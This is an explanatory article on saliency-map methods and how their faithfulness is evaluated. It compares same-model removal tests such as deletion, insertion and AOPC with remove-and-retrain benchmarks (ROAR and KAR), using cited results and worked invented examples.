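# Saliency maps and remove-and-retrain benchmarks: two different questions

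## Saliency maps and the idea of testing them by removal

A saliency method scores each part of an input by its importance to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph the parts are usually pixels, and for a sentence they are words. The scores for one input make up a saliency map, which people usually view as a heat map laid over the picture. Saliency is also called feature attribution or feature importance. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses saliency maps of retinal photographs to find the spots that led a network to its grade of diabetic eye disease.

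In a simpler case from *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a photograph of several sheep to ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, and its output included "cow". Their saliency map for "cow" had its high scores on the one black sheep in the flock. They guessed that the network's training photographs contained few black sheep.

When a network labels a photograph "cow", we can ask which parts of the photograph drove that output, and which parts a new network would need if someone trained it from scratch to recognise cows. The answers can differ. Suppose the existing network relies on a dark coat, although the shape of the head would identify a cow just as well. If someone paints over the coat in every training photograph and trains a new network, the new network will probably learn to use heads and do about as well, even though the coat drove the old network's output. Reliance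 is the use that a particular trained model makes of a part of the input. Informativeness is how much that part helps to identify the correct label, whether or not a given model uses it.

Researchers often don't specify what a saliency map should describe. In a review of seventy papers on interpretability, Hase and Shen complained that authors rarely say whether their scores explain one trained model, the range of models a training procedure can produce, or the task itself. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, still found no consensus on what the maps are for.

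### The classifier and its fixed weights

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each class in a list. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network combines these numbers in many layers of arithmetic, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs labelled examples through the network and changes the weights a little at a time so that the correct class scores higher. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network trained this way on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection.

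"Fixed weights" means that the weights don't change after training. The model is then one particular function, and questions about what it relies on are about that function. Training again from new random starting weights, even on the same photographs, gives a somewhat different function.

The raw score for class $c$ is $S_c$. A final step, softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities by dividing each $\exp(S_c)$ by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The model's "confidence" in a class is this probability, which may not match how often the model is right.

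### How a saliency method computes its scores

If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$, the weights would already be a saliency map: a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, matters a lot. Deep networks are not weighted sums. But close to one given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates them, and its weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took these as the map:

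$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{k}\,|w_{ijk}|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column, and $k$ runs over its three colour values. The map $M$ ranks the pixels by how much a tiny change in each would affect the class score. Computing it takes little time, because one backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives.

The effect of a tiny change may not be the right thing to look at. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, objected that derivatives indicate what would make a picture look more or less like a car to the classifier, not what in the picture counted as evidence for a car. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example in which the gradient fails. Their model, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, has one input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$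 goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map gives no importance to the only input.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by comparing the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images they used a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

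$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the small example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the parts add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path is close enough to the integral.

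However, a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. With a black baseline, a map of the sheep photograph would leave the blackest wool blank, even if the network relied on it heavily.

Sundararajan and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to text, using a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The phrase "how many" got high scores for numerical answers, as one would hope. The word "charles" got high scores for yes-or-no answers, an undesirable association that is useful to know about.

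Two more methods recur in the literature. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids, often 14 by 14, that show where in the image certain patterns occur. It weights each feature map by its average gradient for the class and adds them up into a blurry heat-map.

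The map of the black sheep came from another procedure, RISE, which needs no gradients. It darkens random parts of the picture thousands of times and gives a high score to the pixels that were visible when the network's confidence was high.

These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of one prediction, as cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users of the maps seldom see, such as the baseline.

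### Plausible maps and faithful maps

When saliency maps disagree, we have no known correct map to help us decide which to believe. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already had the correct scores would have no use for a saliency method.

The obvious substitute is to look at the map and judge whether it makes sense. Smilkov and colleagues did this for SmoothGrad, preferring maps that highlighted the object and not the background, though they admitted that nobody can tell beforehand whether the speckle in a raw gradient map is an artefact or accurately shows how the network works. Their criterion assumes that the network uses the object, which may be false. Petsiuk and colleagues mention a network that detects cows by the grass around them, and one that recognises a car partly by the road. A correct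 map would highlight the grass or the road, but this would be counted as a mistake if the map were compared with boxes people had drawn around the cow or the car.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual inspection can be a poor way to judge these maps. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, which destroys what the network has learned. The maps from Guided Backpropagation (a gradient in which the backward pass discards negative values) hardly changed. In the Integrated Gradients maps, a photographed bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores no longer agreed with the original ones. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Plain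 gradients and Grad-CAM did respond to the randomized weights, but a map can change with the weights and still rank the pixels wrongly.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard terms for this. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. They describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no warning that the model reasoned differently.

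Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanations does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

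They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so for any method someone will find an input on which it fails. They call instead for a measure of degree, and removal tests at least give a number.

### Removing the marked parts

If the network relied on the high-scoring pixels, removing them should change its output. Samek and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure for images.

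1. Compute the saliency map for the class that the classifier predicts, and sort the regions of the image from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Record the classifier's score for the intact image.
3. Overwrite the top region with random colours, run the same classifier on the altered image, and record the new score.
4. Overwrite the next region as well, record the score again, and carry on down the list.
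5. Do the same with the regions in random order, as a control.

The procedure is called a same-model removal test because the classifier's weights never change. It needs no correct labels because it tracks the class the model predicted, so it works equally well on a mistake like the black sheep.

Samek and colleagues summarised the result as the "area over the perturbation curve":

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

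Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all test images. A large value means the score fell early and far. Samek and colleagues removed 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, 15.7% of each image, from 5,040 images in each of three collections. The best orderings came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it up at every layer. Gradient maps did worst. On one of the three collections they did worse than the random order, which Samek and colleagues attributed to the images, since these came from a different collection from the one used to train the classifier.

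The most common removal tests today are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. Deletion removes pixels in order from the highest saliency score to the lowest and plots the model's confidence against the share removed. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels in the same order. Both tests measure the area under the curve. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

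With invented numbers, a deletion test on the sheep photograph might give these confidences in "cow":

| Pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.195 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.515 |

Both curves start and end at the same confidence but differ in between. When pixels are removed in the map's order, most of the confidence is gone after the first fifth. The AOPC formula, applied to the same six columns, gives 0.66 for the map's order and 0.39 for the random order.

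Real results can look much like this. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM order over 200 test images, against 0.211 for random order, and insertion areas of 0.888 and 0.605. Differences between serious methods are smaller. On ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues measured a deletion area of 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. RISE had some advantage in this test because it computes its scores by darkening pixels, and the deletion test also blots pixels out.

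For text, removal tests measure comprehensiveness (how much the output changes when the top-ranked words are removed) and sufficiency (how well the output is preserved when only those words are kept). *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts such tests to large language models and corrects for how much text is removed, which depends on each saliency method's scores.

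Jacovi and Goldberg point out that all heat-maps of this kind rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This assumption is shaky, because a network that responds to either of two black sheep may keep its "cow" output when one is removed and lose it only when both are.

### What to put in place of a removed part

A network of this kind requires a full grid of numbers as input, so removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, which can itself affect the output. Samek and colleagues used random colours because they wanted to count a region as relevant only if replacing it with arbitrary values affected the output. Others use black, grey, the average colour of the dataset, or a blur.

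Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for the insertion test and a constant colour for the deletion test. If insertion restores pixels on a plain canvas, an oval patch may lead the classifier to label the image a balloon with high confidence. A blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges and causes less of this. Blurring did not work for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Practice still varies. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average colour for both tests, in 100 steps. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores every map under two replacements, because earlier work had found that the choice of replacement can change the result.

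The classifier trained on whole photographs, and a photograph with a fifth of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in its training data. This mismatch between training and test inputs is called distribution shift. The classifier's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the picture is unfamiliar, and the curve looks the same either way. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to the test of Samek and colleagues in 2017. Hooker and colleagues responded with ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, which also removes the marked pixels from the training images and trains a new model on what is left. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) write the two procedures as one algorithm that differs in a single line, where the same-model test keeps the original weights $\hat\theta$ and ROAR replaces them with new ones, $\hat\theta_{new}$.

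## The case for retraining after removal

Covering part of a photograph with grey removes information only if the network treats grey as a blank. Training on whole photographs does not teach a network to do this, so a grey block is still picture content to it and may resemble pavement or the side of an elephant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) base their case for retraining on this point in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*. The longer version, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, adds an artificial dataset and two more photograph datasets.

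The original network learned to estimate $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given a whole image $x$. A same-model removal test gives it $x^M$, the image after removal, and treats the output as an estimate of $p(y \mid x^M)$, which the network never learned. A fall in accuracy may therefore be due to distribution shift. Hooker and colleagues call the replacement value $c$ uninformative if it is independent of the label and the model has had the chance to learn that it is. A new network trained on the altered images has that chance, because it sees $c$ in images of every class and can learn to ignore it. If its accuracy is still low, the remaining pixels contain less information that a network of this kind can use.

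One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues also liked retraining because neighbouring pixels often carry the same information. If some of that information is left after the removal, a new network will learn to use it, so high accuracy after retraining is a sign that the map missed some of it.

### The procedure

ROAR requires a saliency map for every training and test image. For ImageNet, this means 1.28 million training images and the 50,000 validation images used as the test set. Most earlier removal tests altered fewer than 6,000 images.

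1. Train a ResNet-50 on the unaltered images. Use it to compute a saliency map for each image, for the class that the network predicts.
2. Rank the pixels of each image from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Replace the top-ranked pixels with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue over a sample of images. Do this at five levels, removing 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels, to get five altered copies of the whole dataset.
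4. For each copy, train five new ResNet-50s from random starting weights and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Do the same with pixels in random order, and with pixels in the order given by a Sobel filter, which detects edges.

Nobody knows beforehand how far accuracy ought to fall when, say, half the pixels go, so Hooker and colleagues only compare rankings at the same level of removal. If $A_t(g)$ is the accuracy after removing a fraction $t$ of the pixels in the order given by method $g$, the best method is the one with the lowest $A_t(g)$. A method beats chance if

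$$A_t(g) < A_t(\text{random}).$$

Unlike a deletion curve, which tracks confidence in the predicted class, ROAR counts how often the new networks give the correct label.

Retraining after removal takes a great deal of computing. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 estimators, their word for procedures that score pixels, on three collections of photographs. They used five levels of removal and ran a second test that keeps the top pixels, which required 540 altered datasets and, at five runs each, 2,700 trained networks.

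### An artificial dataset with a known answer

To check the reasoning where the right ranking is known, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four have any connection with the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The random number $z$ determines the label. The fixed vector $a$ is nonzero only in the first four features, so only they contain $z$. A second random number, $\eta$, is unrelated to the label, but the fixed vector $d$ spreads it over all 16 features, where it is much stronger than the signal. The last term adds a little separate noise to each feature.

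The model is a weighted sum of the 16 features, fitted by least squares. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the correct order, in a random order, and in the reverse of the correct order. The reversed order is the worst possible ranking because it puts the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under the reversed order, so the same-model test gave the worst ranking a good score. With retraining, accuracy under the reversed order did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the four informative ones, so only ROAR put the rankings in the right order.

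We can see why this happens in a smaller invented example with three features:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \frac{2z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A model that computes $x_2 - x_3$ gets $z/5$, which always has the right sign, so its predictions are always correct. Replacing $x_3$ with its average, 0, changes the result to $z/5 + \eta$, and the same model is then correct only about 56% of the time. $x_3$ alone is useless for predicting the label; the model used it to cancel the noise in $x_2$. A new model trained without $x_3$ can compute $x_2 - x_1 = z/10$ and is always correct again. The same-model test correctly detects that the old model depended on $x_3$, but it would give a wrong answer to someone who wanted to know where the evidence was, because $x_3$ was never evidence for either label.

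This is the only experiment in the paper with a known answer. Another NeurIPS reviewer observed that the other experiments use ROAR to judge saliency methods without testing ROAR itself, but thought this acceptable as long as nobody agrees on what such a test should do.

### Results on photographs

The large experiments used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food101 (photographs of 101 dishes). A ResNet-50 classifies 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. When 90% of the pixels are replaced at random, its accuracy falls to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. New networks trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reach 63.53%.

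Accuracy falls by about 76 points without retraining and by about 13 points with it. Lost information about the label can explain at most about 13 of those points, since a network of the same design recovers the rest from the remaining pixels. The other 63 are lost because the original network can't handle pictures that are mostly grey. This is strong evidence for the argument's premise, at least for heavy removal of scattered pixels. In the 2018 experiments, the gap also appeared at every level of removal for gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop.

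Retraining also shows how redundant photographs are. In the 2018 version of the paper, new networks still reached 45.40% accuracy with 99% of the pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues suggest this is because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

Besides the three base methods, Hooker and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies of each image, and two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares every score before averaging the maps. The public SmoothGrad code did this by default, although the SmoothGrad paper did not describe it. VarGrad takes the variance of each pixel's scores over the noisy copies. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared give nearly the same ranking when the average score is close to zero.

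The table shows the new networks' percentage accuracy with the top 90% of pixels removed. Lower accuracy counts in a method's favour.

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edges | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
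| SmoothGrad, from gradients | 70.10 | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

All three base methods do worse here than random removal and worse than an edge detector that has no access to the network. The differences are small when fewer pixels are removed. Guided Backprop is slightly better than random order at 10% removal (72.29% accuracy against 72.65% on ImageNet), but it no longer leads at 30%.

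SmoothGrad does even worse than the plain gradient. It uses 15 maps instead of one, yet removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers a new network's accuracy less on all three datasets. On Food101, accuracy is 83.97% after the top 10% of SmoothGrad's pixels are removed and 83.14% after the top 90% are removed, a drop of less than one point even though another 80% of the image is gone.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad perform far better than all the other methods. They also greatly improve the other two base methods. On ImageNet, squaring and averaging lowers the accuracy after retraining from 68.20% to 29.41% for Integrated Gradients, and from 70.38% to 15.53% for Guided Backprop. Squaring alone has some effect, because it ranks a pixel with a large negative score as high as one with a large positive score, but it explained only a small part of the gain in the 2018 experiments. Hooker and colleagues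 noticed that the two successful methods tend to remove whole objects, but did not give a full explanation of the gain.

The base methods have also done poorly on other datasets. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 90% removal on three smaller datasets, using a different network for each. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, new networks reached 78.62% accuracy after random removal and 97.02% after removal in the order of Integrated Gradients. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they reached 63.34% and 79.54%. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad also did worse than random on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues think the problem is the order of removal, which leaves pixels with negative scores in place, rather than the methods themselves. They keep the retraining but change what gets removed.

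Another reviewer saw the results as a weakness of the benchmark because ROAR scores barely differed among the methods other than the two winners, and the paper did little to explain why. The same reviewer suspected that the score might depend on how coarse or fine a map is, and asked for a test of Grad-CAM, which produces blurry maps. The maps in the table all assign scores pixel by pixel, so the results don't settle this question. The committee accepted the paper by Hooker and colleagues after what it called an extensive and controversial discussion, and asked for significant changes to the exposition.

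### Keeping the top pixels

In the same paper, Hooker and colleagues also proposed the reverse of ROAR, called Keep And Retrain (KAR). KAR keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces all the others before retraining. In KAR, high accuracy counts in a method's favour, because the pixels it picked were enough for a new network to learn from.

Hooker and colleagues judged KAR "a poor discriminator between estimators". In the 2018 experiments, the gap between the best and worst methods never exceeded 7.08 points under KAR but reached 59.6 points under ROAR. They concluded that finding pixels worth keeping is easier than finding the pixels whose loss does the most damage.

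The results for random order suggest a simpler reason for the narrow range on ImageNet. A new network reaches 63.60% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels and only 76.68% with whole images, so a method that picks pixels better than chance can improve on the random result by about 13 points. Under ROAR, it can lower accuracy by more than 60 points, from the random result of 63.53% to almost zero.

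The detailed results give some reason to take KAR more seriously than Hooker and colleagues did. These are the accuracies on ImageNet when the new networks get only a tenth of the pixels, either the top tenth (KAR) or the bottom tenth (ROAR with 90% removal):

| Ranking | Top tenth kept | Bottom tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
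| Guided Backprop | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 53.38 | 10.41 |

For Integrated Gradients, the two columns are only about two points apart. The pixels it ranks lowest are almost as useful to a new network as those it ranks highest, and both sets are more useful than a random tenth. SmoothGrad-Squared separates useful pixels from useless ones very well, but its top tenth is no better than a random tenth. VarGrad's top tenth is ten points worse. One possible reason is that the highlighted pixels sit close together on one object and many repeat one another, while a random tenth covers the whole picture. ROAR and KAR therefore favor different methods.

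KAR also separates the methods better on the other two collections. On Birdsnap, with a tenth of the pixels kept, accuracy ranges from 47.76% to 65.36% across the saliency methods, compared with 37.24% for random order. Cai and colleagues dispute the original verdict, arguing that ROAR looked so discriminating because it compared methods that rank by signed scores with methods that rank by size alone. In their test on STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes, keeping the top tenth of pixels gave 71.99% accuracy for Integrated Gradients, 62.71% for SmoothGrad and 60.19% for random order.

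### What a new network can tell us about the old one

An obvious objection to ROAR is that it never tests the network whose decisions the maps are supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is "not the same as the model on which" they computed the maps, even though the architecture is the same. They defend the test by considering what can happen when the marked pixels are removed.

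If accuracy drops, the removed pixels contained information about the label that the new network could not get elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues think the original network, which had the same design and task, very likely used this information. A larger drop than random removal causes is therefore evidence in favor of the map.

Suppose instead that accuracy stays the same because the removed pixels were no use to the model. Such pixels may still contain information, but in a form that this kind of model can't use. A linear model, for example, can't use a feature whose relation to the label is purely non-linear. Removing that feature and retraining the model doesn't change its accuracy, so a map that marked the feature as important gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues say the test should behave this way.

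Accuracy may also stay the same because the removed information is redundant, meaning that it is also present in another part of the image. For example, if someone paints over the dark coats of cows, a new network may learn to recognise the cows by their heads. The map may still have been right to mark the coats. Hooker and colleagues concede that accuracy might not fall until every copy of the information is gone. They therefore measure it at several levels of removal, up to 90%, expecting that a good ranking will at some point have removed all the copies and a poor one will not.

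Hooker and colleagues also name models for which retraining after removal fails. One is a decision stump, a rule that uses only one feature. Suppose that features A and D carry the same information and the stump uses A. The correct map marks A but not D. If we remove A and retrain, the new stump switches to D and accuracy doesn't change. A random ranking will sometimes remove both features early, which lowers accuracy, so it can score better than the correct map. For such a model, they advise computing the map again after each round of retraining, so that D is marked once the stump has switched to it. For models whose training drops some features altogether, as happens with L1 regularisation (a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero), they advise blanking out the ignored features before retraining, so that the new model can't use them.

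Hooker and colleagues consider these precautions unnecessary for deep networks, because every pixel can contribute to the output. Their defence depends heavily on this claim, which they say their experiments support. They add that recomputing the maps after every round would in any case have required too much computation at their scale. The reviewer who praised the idea of retraining was not fully convinced and asked what ROAR measures, since people usually want a saliency map to show how their existing model makes its decisions.

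### Retraining in recent work

Several recent authors still accept the argument for retraining. Sarpong and Commey, in their 2026 survey of the mathematics behind saliency methods, call ROAR and KAR together "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria in the literature", because retraining explicitly controls for distribution shift. Their reservation is that every point on the curve needs a full round of training. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits ROAR with showing that the drop in a deletion test reflects both importance and distribution shift, although its own test generates a new input without retraining the model.

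Others use retraining as one test among several. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, propose a version of Integrated Gradients that moves from the baseline to the image by adding broad structure first and fine detail later. They ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and regard it as a more rigorous test of importance than those without retraining. They also ran same-model removal tests and checked whether the maps highlighted the right part of the image, because they consider it an empirical question whether one path gives more faithful maps than another.

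*Certified, Not Explained* (2026) applies the method in a small medical test. It studies a classifier for nodule scans that divides each image into 64 patches and scores them with a built-in gate. To avoid the distribution shift of a deletion test, the paper adds a test it calls "ROAR-lite". For each ranking of the patches, it overwrites the top 16 with the value for air and trains a new classifier on the altered images. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and lower scores mean that the overwriting removed more information.

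Removing the patches that the model's hidden attention ranked highest gave 0.702, and the gate's ranking was not significantly different. Removing the 16 patches in the middle of the image, which requires no saliency map, gave 0.647. The nodule was in the middle of every image, so this fixed square removed most of the relevant content. When the images were shifted to move the nodule off-center, the gate's ranking removed more information than the square did. A random ranking would have been too weak a baseline here, and ROAR tests on images with a regular layout should probably include a fixed square as well.

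Both runs used one random seed and one level of removal, and *Certified, Not Explained* acknowledges that the retrained classifier is not the model it set out to explain. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists ten papers that retrain models in this or a similar way. It considers retraining valuable for comparing saliency methods, but notes that the result doesn't directly assess the explanation of any specific input.

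## The case that a retrained model answers another question

A saliency map is meant to show which pixels an existing model relies on. ROAR scores the map by the accuracy of new models trained on images with the highest-ranked pixels removed, and that accuracy depends on what information the images still contain. Critics therefore object that ROAR measures how informative the removed pixels are rather than how much the original model relied on them.

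Hooker and colleagues sometimes mix up the two questions. They say their subject is the influence of an input feature on "the prediction made by a model", which is reliance. But they conclude that a small subset of features is "sufficient for the actual decision making" because networks trained on a random tenth of the pixels reach high accuracy. That accuracy measures what new networks can do with a tenth of the pixels, not how the original network decides.

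### One model, many training runs, or the task

Hase and Shen list three things that importance scores could explain:

- how one trained model, with its weights fixed, uses each feature;
- how models use each feature when the same training procedure, with its random elements, produces many of them from the same dataset;
- how much each feature helps to solve the task, either in theory or for a given training procedure, family of models and dataset.

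Integrated Gradients and similar methods compute their scores from the weights of one trained model, so their maps describe that model. A removal test that doesn't retrain the model also evaluates that model, although it has problems with distribution shift.

To find out what a training procedure tends to produce, we would train many networks on the unaltered images and test what each relies on. ROAR also trains several networks, but on images that lack the marked pixels, so they may rely on different features than networks trained on whole images. ROAR measures how well a ResNet-50 can learn the task without those pixels, which is how solvable the task is for one training procedure and one family of models.

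Hase and Shen complain that the field has no accepted set of tests for each of these questions. As a result, it is hard to find more than a couple of papers that compare saliency methods on the same tests.

### An example with two features

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. The label is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Feature A equals the label in 90% of cases and feature B in 80%, and for a given label their errors are independent. The trained model ignores A and always outputs the value of B, so it is right 80% of the time.

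Training may produce a model that uses B, for instance because B is easier to learn, even though a better model would use A. Cai and colleagues point out that standard machine-learning theory does not guarantee that a trained model uses features in proportion to how useful they are.

The correct saliency map for this model ranks B first and gives A a score of zero. A wrong map ranks A first. For each map, we remove the top-ranked feature from every input by replacing it with 0, which is the average value of each feature.

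| | Correct map (removes B) | Wrong map (removes A) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a retrained model | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the original model | 50% | 80% |

A new model trained without B learns to use A and is right 90% of the time, while one trained without A has to use B and is right 80% of the time. ROAR gives a better score to the map whose marked feature leaves lower accuracy when removed, so it favors the map that marks A, even though the original model uses only B. The same-model test gives the opposite result. With B fixed at 0, the original model gives the same output for every input and is right half of the time, while removing A changes nothing.

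The correct map also does worse than a random ranking. Random removal takes A from half of the inputs and B from the other half, so a new model that uses whichever feature is left will be right 85% of the time. To pass ROAR's test, a map must lower accuracy below that. The correct map fails because the new model is still right 90% of the time, while the wrong map passes with 80%.

On ImageNet, Hooker and colleagues found that removing a large share of pixels in the order ranked by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients hurt the accuracy of newly trained networks less than removing the same share at random. The example shows that correct maps can produce such a result, so it doesn't prove that these maps are wrong, though they may be.

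We can also use the example to answer each question that Hase and Shen separate. For the question about many training runs, suppose that four runs in five produce a model that uses only A, and the rest produce a model that uses only B. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost without each feature.

| Question | Loss without A | Loss without B |
|---|---|---|
| The given model, weights fixed | 0 | 30 |
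| Average over training runs, weights fixed in each | 32 | 6 |
| The best model that anyone could train | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the loss from removing B is zero because the best model with both features and the best model with A alone are each right 90% of the time. When A and B disagree, A is more often right, so B never changes the decision.

So 30, 6 and 0 can each be a correct answer to "how important is B?" A saliency map for the given model should agree with the first row, but ROAR gives higher scores to maps that agree with the last.

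In 2019, a NeurIPS reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper raised such a case, using MNIST digits with a grey patch in a corner whose shade reveals the digit during training. Suppose a network looks only at the patch. A faithful map marks the corner, but a new network trained on images without the corner can learn to read the digit itself, and its accuracy stays high. The reviewer asked whether ROAR would then score the faithful map below one that also marks the digit, which the original network ignores. By the reasoning of the two-feature example, it would. This is a serious drawback because people make saliency maps in large part to catch models that rely on the wrong thing.

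### What the critics say ROAR measures

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) state the objection most bluntly in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. They define model interpretability as understanding how a model will behave on given data, and data interpretability as understanding the unknown random process that generates the data. They observe that a retrained model may do as well as the original simply because the removed feature correlates with another feature in the dataset. They conclude that ROAR measures "data interpretability, rather than model interpretability", and gives little insight into how the original model decides.

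They propose measures that leave the model unchanged. The importance of a feature, they argue, should be proportional to how imprecise the prediction would become if we didn't know the feature's value:

$$|a_i| \;\propto\; \int \ell\big(y^*, f_i(x_i)\big)\, p(x_i)\, dx_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $y^*$ is the model's own output for the given input. The function $f_i$ is the model with all other features held at their actual values. The integral runs over the values that feature $i$ could take, weighted by their probability $p(x_i)$, and $\ell$ measures how far the new output is from $y^*$. In the two-feature example, a random value for A never changes the output, so A should score zero. A random value for B changes the output half of the time, so this measure favors the correct map without any training.

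The formula changes one feature at a time, so it would miss cases where a model responds to either of two features. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez therefore add a measure for groups, which is the smallest number of top-ranked features that keep the output nearly the same when all the others vary. They tried it on one news item and a network that sorts news by topic. The number was 6 words for Integrated Gradients and 17 for plain gradients. As a check, they kept those words and replaced all the others with random ones. The network gave the same topic for 76% and 77% of the altered texts, respectively.

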